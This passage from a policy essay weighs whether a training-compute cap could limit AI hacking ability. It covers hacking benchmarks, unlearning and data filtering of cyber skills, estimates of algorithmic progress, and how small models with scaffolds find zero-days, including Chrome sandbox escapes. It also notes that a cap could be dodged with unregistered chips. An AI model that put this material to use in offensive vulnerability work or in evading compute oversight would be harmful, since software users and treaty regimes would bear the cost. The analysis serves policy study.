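| Hacking, 291 tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software, late 2024 to spring 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
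| Software, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The recent estimates for hacking are close to those for software, though slightly slower. They are very uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and it warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. However, AISI's February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out.

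The *levels* of hacking and programming ability are further apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a software horizon of about 12 hours, four times its hacking horizon in the Lyptus study. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, hacking would be about 11 months behind programming. But the confidence interval for the software horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the Lyptus figure rises steeply when models get more tokens, so the lag could be far shorter.

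Similar doubling times are also weaker evidence than they look, because two abilities can grow quickly over the same years without one causing the other. A more informative test would compare many models released at about the same time to see whether those that code better also hack better. There doesn't seem to be a published study that does this across companies.

The few available comparisons mostly suggest that hacking ability rises with general coding ability. Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench attacks and wrote no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Anthropic thinks any hacking skill it has probably comes from its general capabilities. But a model designed for programming is not necessarily good at hacking. When Meta tested its Code World Model on security knowledge and capture-the-flag challenges, it did about as well as other open models or worse.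 General strength in reasoning and long tasks seems to matter too.

### Where the two abilities come apart

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a jump in hacking ability specifically. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single score, the Cyber-ECI, and plotted it against release date. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

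Most of the tests in the index measure exploit writing. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in *finding* flaws. After its release, 21 major organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But the amount of searching also rose sharply, because Anthropic was offering partner organisations up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

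The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. A result from one very clean codebase isn't conclusive, but it suggests that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI thinks the newer model's advantage in discovery lies more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms. The ability to write exploits helps with both.

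The 7-month lead may reflect a jump in general ability rather than in hacking alone. The Cyber-ECI compares a model with the trend in earlier hacking scores, so a model that is unusually good at everything would also be ahead. Mythos Preview was a strong general model, and including it also shortens the doubling time of METR's software horizon, though only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models well, so the difference between the jumps in hacking and software ability is hard to judge.

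Opus 5 is stronger evidence that hacking ability can lag behind general coding ability. It scored higher on Frontier-Bench than every other model Anthropic compared it with, including Fable 5, the generally available model of the same class as Mythos 5. It also crashed almost exactly as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5. Yet it achieved less than a third as many full hijacks, and in Firefox it produced 131 working exploits, compared with Mythos 5's 221. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's hacking tests.

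So two models can be about equally good at programming and at finding flaws while one is much better at exploiting them. Mythos 5 might have had some training that Opus 5 lacked, or it might have been slightly more reliable at each step, which would make a large difference over a long chain of steps. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for a treaty. A rule about training content could limit exploit writing if training made the difference, but if reliability did, the gap will close as ordinary coding models improve.

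AISI's tests suggest that the ability to move through a network is harder to separate from general coding ability than exploit writing is. AISI judged an early version of Opus 5 to be about as good as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly protected company networks from the inside.

### Attempts to remove hacking skill

A developer can try to produce a model without hacking ability by steering training away from it, deleting the relevant text from the training data, or removing the ability after training.

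In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving its other capabilities intact. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports large gains in coding and other areas. For example, accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's test results that the model was better than Opus 4.6 in general but similar at hacking.

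This suggests that hacking ability can be separated from general coding ability, at least for a single release. But it is only one case, and nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that Anthropic did not hold back. By Opus 5, later the same year, leaving out cyber training was no longer enough to keep hacking ability from rising steeply.

The second way is data filtering, in which a developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. Filtering is attractive because, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. The paper cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Filtering made that model ten times more resistant to retraining for misuse than the best safeguards added after training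 did.

But the successes the paper cites are in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering can work there because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular facts in particular documents, which a model can miss without becoming worse at writing letters or programs. Hacking is probably much harder to filter out. To stop a model from noticing the missing check on the library's loans page, a developer would have to delete every good tutorial on building websites, because they all explain that check. The FFmpeg flaw follows from how computers store whole numbers, which beginners learn early on. Public code collections are also full of repairs, each of which shows a flaw and how to correct it. Even in easier subjects, filtering whole documents can remove a lot of useful text, because unwanted passages often occur in harmless documents. The paper therefore proposes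 filtering individual tokens.

The third way is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. This requires a "forget set" of texts or questions that represent the subject. Two studies of unlearning for cybersecurity had quite different results.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports success in making a model far worse at answering offensive security questions. The researchers trained it on questions and answers made from WMDP-cyber, a set of material on dangerous security knowledge. The model lost very little on general knowledge or on harmless computing questions, which the researchers included to check whether the training also damaged closely related knowledge.

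*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that a model's general capabilities dropped sharply when the researchers used a forget set based on CTFTime, a website about capture-the-flag contests. This may be because contest material is full of ordinary code. Forget sets generated by a language model worked about as well as those chosen by experts.

The successful result is less relevant to a treaty than it appears, because the test was multiple choice and measured whether a model can pick out the right statement about an attack. Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg flaw by reading code and experimenting, which a model could do without knowing the name of any attack. A model with internet access could also look up a missing fact. A convincing test would remove the hacking skill from a strong coding agent, then measure the agent on both something like OSS-Fuzz and ordinary bug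 repair. If it still repaired memory errors well but could no longer find or exploit them, that would show that hacking skill can be separated from general coding skill.

### How much coding ability a cap would have to limit

The answer depends on which part of hacking the cap is for.

A cap on the ability to find flaws would be almost the same as a cap on coding ability. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are equally good at both, and Opus 4.6 was already finding dozens of real bugs in Firefox. Anthropic seems to accept that it can't withhold this ability from programmers, who need it to write secure programs. The filters on Opus 5 let ordinary customers search source code for vulnerabilities but block the writing of exploits.

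A cap has more room to limit exploit writing without taking away useful coding models. Opus 4.8 was a capable programming model from the first half of 2026, but it wrote only 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and hijacked no programs in the OSS-Fuzz test. If states had halted progress at that level, programmers would have kept a very useful assistant but gone without Opus 5, which more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench. Keeping exploit writing rare by holding back models as a whole would have meant giving up roughly that much coding ability.

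Time horizons show a similar pattern. If a cap had frozen hacking at the three-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, it would have frozen software work at about 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models have since reached as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. A cap at the Opus 4.6 level would still have allowed AI to do a great deal of programming, but it would have prevented most of the progress that developers made during 2026.

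States could soften this trade-off by adding a rule against training models on cyber tasks. Judging by Opus 4.7, such a rule might hold back hacking ability for one generation while coding ability advances, but judging by Opus 5, the effect then seems to fade. Inspectors would also have to decide whether training a model to repair memory errors counts as cyber training, since the model must first learn to find them.

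## Turning a hacking threshold into a limit on training compute

An inspector can count the operations in a planned training run, but can't tell from the plan whether the finished model will be able to break into a hardened network. So the drafters of a cap against hacking would have to translate an ability into a number of operations. On paper this takes four steps:

1. Choose the ability and a test for it.
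2. Among the models that pass the test, find the one with the least training compute.
3. Estimate how much compute its developer used.
4. Set the cap some way below that estimate, as a safety margin.

### A trial run

Suppose the drafters set the threshold at completing "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a small company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April 2026. But the first model to pass a test isn't necessarily the one trained with the least compute, and outsiders can't rank the passing models by compute because developers mostly keep those figures secret.

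They have to guess even Mythos Preview's compute, and they usually start from the hardware. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100 chips. Each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real training might run at 40% of that speed. Over three months, or about 7.9 million seconds, this comes to

200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

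That chip speed is for 8-bit numbers. An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the same chips would have done about half as many operations in the same three months. A treaty would have to specify whether 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally.

In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the same forum, Vladimir Nesov uses a lower figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, a model of the same class. To leave a safety margin, a drafter might divide this figure by three and set the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be convenient because California and New York already use that number to define frontier models. But even if the estimate is right, it will soon be out of date.

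### How fast the number falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

where C(0) is the compute needed today. The table applies this to an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, using three published estimates of g.

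| g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.7 years |

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Within about two to four years, developers could train a model that reaches the hacking threshold without exceeding even that strict cap.

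A safety margin lasts less time than one might expect. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a cap set m times lower than today's requirement holds for ln m / ln g years. The cautious drafter's threefold margin would last a year if g is 3, about seven months if g is 6, and less than five months if g is 16. A tenfold margin would last about 25, 15 or 10 months for the same values of g.

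To keep the ability out of reach for five years, states would have to cap training compute at 4 × 10²³, 1.3 × 10²² or about 10²⁰ FLOP, depending on g. MIRI's agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. At full rated speed, those chips could reach the three caps in ten months, nine days and less than two hours, respectively.

States could instead lower the cap every year, and Miotti's draft treaty provides for annual reviews partly for this reason. But states would need to know g. After three years, a schedule based on g = 3 would put the cap about 150 times higher than one based on g = 16. Lowering the cap too slowly would allow models that can hack, while lowering it too fast would ban many that can't.

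A fixed cap would also block more models over time, because more developers will reach it as they buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A cap fixed at that level would block these models, including some that are poor at hacking, but allow models trained efficiently enough to stay under it.

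### Why the estimates run from 3 to 16

The lowest estimate, 3, comes from a 2024 study that covered only pre-training. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers have since made large gains by training models to reason, which happens after pre-training, so 3 is probably too low for current models.

The estimate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score, and assumed that the score depends on training compute F in this way:

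score = k log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, so that only the compute differed. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

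The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone would give a g of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone would give 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50, and if g were 1, a cap would not erode at all.

The estimate of 16 is from a 2025 forum post by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. Scher used a more direct method. For each of several capability levels, he found models that had reached it with less and less compute and measured how quickly the requirement fell. The median across levels was 16. His overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

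Each of these trends depends on a handful of models, so one unusual pair of models can distort it badly. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, g would be 5¹², or more than 200 million. Taking the median reduces the influence of such cases.

Scher also measured catch-up, which is slightly different. It is how little compute later developers need to match an ability that some model already has. They can train a small model on a large model's output, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger one.

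Which rate matters depends on what the cap is for. If states want to stop more models from matching Mythos Preview, they should worry about catch-up, because developers can distill the ability from a model that already has it. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't by itself produce an ability that no model yet has. A cap meant to prevent new abilities would therefore probably erode more slowly, and prevention is also the purpose a cap suits best.

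In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, the benchmark study's first author, gives a personal best guess for g of about 10, including training after pre-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the restrictions on algorithm research in MIRI's agreement would only partly slow the erosion. Nobody seems to have measured g for hacking. It is probably similar to the general rate, given how closely hacking ability has followed coding ability, but exploit writing could differ.

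### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published the first solid evidence of how little compute it can take to train a frontier model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about whether developers should set limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

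Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added the same day that many had taken considerably less. He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other training after pre-training, as backslashN points out.

Anthropic had led people to expect otherwise. In March 2025, it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

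According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a lower regulatory threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He says that a law covering only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP can miss very capable models, and that this is why an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face fell outside regulation. He also argues that much of the recent improvement in models has come from better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ in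 California's SB 53 as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he estimates the training compute of the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

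McCandlish's argument supports a low threshold for regulation, where a developer that crosses it has to publish a safety framework and report incidents. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer mostly faces extra paperwork. A cap at the same level would stop the developer from training the model, so states can't simply use the same threshold for a cap.

The disclosure still counts against a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, because most of the year's Claude models would have complied with it. Anthropic did not say which ones. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the cap, Opus 5 might be, and the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. If that is right, the cap would have allowed Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview.

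AISI judged Opus 5 to be roughly a match for Mythos Preview on small, weakly protected networks. If Anthropic trained Opus 5 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a cap based on Mythos Preview in April would have failed before the end of the year. Nesov also thinks better methods have cut the compute needed for a model like Fable 5 to about 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, the cautious drafter's margin is already gone.

A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP might have stopped many of these models, but Anthropic hasn't said whether any of them are below that level. Even if none are, 10 to 25 months from now an ability that currently takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 10²⁵, depending on which of the three estimates of g is used.

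The disclosure also worries people who want to police training by monitoring large chip clusters. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposed international slowdown. Plan A says it is safe to publish new algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier training takes less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier and that the pause would have to be shorter.

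### Using more tokens instead of more training

A training cap also doesn't limit how long people run a model once it exists. In Lyptus Research's study of hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt, and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress, without further training.

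The extra computing is tiny compared with training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process 10 million tokens. That is one fifty-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A government could try to limit this computing too, but it would have to monitor everyday chip use rather than look for a few enormous projects.

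Inference compute, the computing used to run a model, also makes the second step of the conversion ambiguous, because the token budget affects which model counts as the least-trained one with the ability. A fixed budget like the one Anterola and colleagues propose makes the test repeatable, but an attacker could use more tokens. In *AI #172*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown's recommendation that companies' safety frameworks take inference compute into account and estimate abilities at several budgets. A cap would have to assume the largest budget a serious attacker might use. Some weaker models would pass the test at that budget, so the cap would have to be lower than one based on a smaller budget.

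More tokens probably can't make up for every weakness. They help when a model sometimes gets a step right and can tell that it has, because it can keep trying, but they help much less if it never has the right idea. Epoch AI found that general capabilities have improved two to three times faster among reasoning models than among other models. But developers scaled up inference and reinforcement learning at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent progress is due to longer runs.

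### How much a cap would still slow progress

Supporters of a cap can reply that it doesn't have to hold forever, because defenders get more time to prepare if hacking ability grows more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much more time.

In the model, an AI's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. Under the model's assumptions, this implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of total research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

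The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

These delays depend on some strong assumptions, most importantly that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research rapidly improve AI without more chips. If AI labour matters more than assumed, as McCandlish's expectation of faster progress suggests, the delays would be shorter.

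The model also assumes that time horizons will keep responding to extra training compute as they have so far. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. A single straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the data well, though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

The forecasts also describe a slowdown in *all* research compute, whereas a cap limits only the size of each run. Companies could keep expanding their experiments. But the model can be adapted to this case. In its equations, growth in time horizons comes from two sources, growth in training compute and improvement in algorithms. A cap that binds removes the first. If training compute would otherwise grow by a factor of c a year, the share of growth that remains is

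ln g / (ln g + ln c).

The time horizons of OpenAI's models doubled about every seven months, and its research compute grew at nearly the same rate, so c is roughly 3.3. If g is 3, about 48% of the growth remains, and the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 15. It lengthens to 12 months if g is 6, and to 10 months if g is 16.

A cap would therefore slow progress noticeably even if algorithms improve very fast, though the slowdown would be smallest in that case. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, which would give a doubling time of 9 to 12 months under a cap. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and with the same three shares, a cap would lengthen that to between 5 and 7.5 months.

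The slowdown might be larger, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some measured algorithmic progress may therefore result from larger training runs, and a cap would stop that part too.

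Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also expects limits on hardware to slow progress without stopping it. The biggest historical advances needed a lot of compute before they showed their value, but three smaller improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in a test on a small model.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is less encouraging for supporters of a cap. It catalogues the pre-training innovations in two prominent open models and estimates how many of them researchers could have developed under various compute limits. Half would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. FlashAttention, a widely used method of speeding up training, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to develop, less than a thousandth of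 what even MIRI's cap would allow in one run.

States that mainly want to gain time would probably do better to limit a company's total research compute than the size of its largest run. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap is such a limit. It would slow experiments as well as training, but it has no threshold tied to a particular hacking ability.

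## What small, specialised and openly released models can do below a cap

A training cap restricts only new models above the limit. Developers could still train smaller models, and anyone could keep using existing ones. How much a cap achieves therefore depends on how well people can hack with the models still available. These might include a small model trained only for security, a modest model inside a well-designed system, or a strong model whose parameters are already public.

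### Models trained for security

Several groups have trained small language models on security texts. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier ones with 7 to 13 billion parameters, such as Foundation-Sec-8B and DeepHat-V1-7B. These models are good at classifying weaknesses and reasoning about them, but they can't explore a codebase or run commands. IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models have 4 to 20 billion parameters. According to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, the largest and smallest came first and second, ahead of frontier models, at matching reported vulnerabilities to the right type of weakness. This task is useful for sorting bug reports but doesn't test hacking.

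Vijay and colleagues at Cisco trained their Antares models, which have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to find the files that contain a security flaw. They started from small IBM models, trained them on security reasoning and examples of code searches, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for naming the right files. The test has 500 tasks from 290 real projects. In each task, the model gets the general category of a flaw and read-only access to a project, and has to name the files that contain the flaw.

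Antares-3B had an F1 score of 0.223, close to GPT-5.5's and better than that of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is more than 200 times as large. F1 combines the share of named files that are flawed with the share of flawed files that the model names. A perfect model would score 1, so both Antares-3B and GPT-5.5 are wrong most of the time. Running Antares-3B on all 500 tasks took about 15 minutes on one H100 and cost less than a dollar, compared with more than $100 for a frontier model.

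No plausible cap would stop this kind of work. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 3-billion-parameter model on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 takes about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of what even MIRI's agreement would allow. Specialising an existing model of that size takes far less, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per billion tokens, so a developer could train it on more than 500 billion further tokens before having to report anything under that agreement.

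Security training also improves large models. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test built from known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both at writing exploits. Vijay and colleagues point out that CyberGym assumes the flaw's location is already known, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can find flaws in unfamiliar code.

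noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". A cap that counted only pre-training would have missed the improvement. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models is meant to cover such cases, but it would have stopped GLM-5.3 only if Z.ai needed more compute than that.

### Small general models and AISLE's test

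Some small models with no special security training are useful for finding flaws. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, tested this soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight.

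All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, even the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

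The models were also prone to false alarms. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Five reported a vulnerability at least once, and three of those did so every time. A tool like that would overwhelm a software maintainer with worthless reports. An attacker can tolerate more false alarms, but still has to check each report.

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models, because recognising a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding that function among millions of lines of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the prompts contained hints. The OpenBSD prompt, for example, named the operations that go wrong. The essay also notes that AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

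Good evidence supports this objection. The essay describes an experiment in which Semgrep, which makes code scanners, gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most failed even when told which function to look at. In *Ulysses* (2026), an AI agent exploited 4 of 25 vulnerable web applications when it had to locate the flaw itself, and 10 when the researchers told it where to look.

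But the models that failed Semgrep's test were far stronger than most of those that passed Fort's, so much of the difference must come from the prompts and the set-up. Semgrep's result therefore doesn't show that small models are too weak, and it is harder to argue that a cap on model size would prevent such finds.

AISLE then searched for flaws without hand-picking the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, asks it for flaws, and has the model review its own findings several times. The company ran it for ten hours on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the review. AISLE staff examined the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants, and some turned out to be real. A FreeBSD maintainer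 confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that had apparently been there for 26 years. All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD and tests of six models, cost less than $100.

In separate tests on the file with the showcased FreeBSD flaw, GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, and it did not wrongly report it in three more runs on the repaired version. Fort admits that the scanner would probably miss many complex logical errors and many of the flaws that AISLE's full system has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He does not claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw. The final review also relied on coding assistants that may have been much stronger than the scanner. Still, the experiment shows that a small model can pick out some real flaws in a large codebase if someone sends it every file, which answers the objection for simple memory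 errors but not for subtle flaws.

### Systems built around a model

AISLE's scanner is a simple scaffold. More elaborate scaffolds divide the work among several AI agents and conventional security tools, and can be very effective.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, DARPA planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. The seven teams' systems together found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. The teams mostly combined commercial language models with established methods such as fuzzing, which tests a program with random inputs. So models from mid-2025 were already good enough for much of this work.

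*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* describes AgentFlow, which automatically improves the scaffold, or harness. The harness determines which agents exist, what tools each may use and how they exchange information. AgentFlow tests a harness, identifies where it fails and proposes changes. The researchers ran it on Google's Chrome browser with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters. It found ten zero-days, and Google confirmed all ten. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

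The search used 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 to $4 an hour that Vijay and colleagues give for renting an H100, it would cost roughly $65,000 to $130,000, which is a lot for a lone criminal but little for a government. MIRI's agreement would require states to register such a cluster, since it is far above the threshold of 16 H100s. But if the chips were H100s and the search could run on fewer of them for proportionally longer, someone with 16 unregistered H100s could complete it in twelve weeks.

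AgentFlow is the best evidence that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model on well-defended software. It found ten vulnerabilities, but turning a sandbox flaw into a reliable exploit can take much more work.

Scaffolds can help with that later work too. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested AI agents on commercial programs without access to their source code. General-purpose agents were almost as good as specialised ones at finding flaws but struggled to prove that the flaws were real. With suitable debugging tools, they became competitive at that as well. The project found 39 zero-days in Windows services and drivers. Its agents ran on frontier models, though, so it is unclear how much the same tools would help a small model.

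When a very small model is used to find software flaws, the scaffold around it may account for nearly all of the result. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with agents that all used the same 1.2-billion-parameter model. They built the agents into a pipeline with text patterns typical of dangerous code, a hand-made collection of test inputs, and a tool that detects memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

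They then removed the patterns, the hand-made inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. The agents pointed to the right line for two of the nine flaws but couldn't produce an input that triggered any of them. In the full pipeline, the patterns and test inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds. Only one find was credited to the model, and another component also made it.

This is closer to evidence that tiny models can't hack, though it is sometimes taken as proof that they can. The researchers had also refined the pipeline on these same nine flaws, so its perfect score doesn't predict how well it would do on other software. Their main conclusion, which seems right, is that a single score for a model and its scaffold can't show which of the two produced the result. They cite a programming test on which the same model solved from 20% to 80% of tasks, depending on the scaffold.

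That is a serious problem for a compute cap, because building a harness takes no training compute. A supporter of restrictions can reply that most criminals lack the expertise to build a good harness. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but point out that the state-backed groups and organised criminals whom policymakers worry about have that expertise, and that a harness becomes available to everyone once it is published.

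### Open-weight models

An attacker who wants a stronger model than these can download one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

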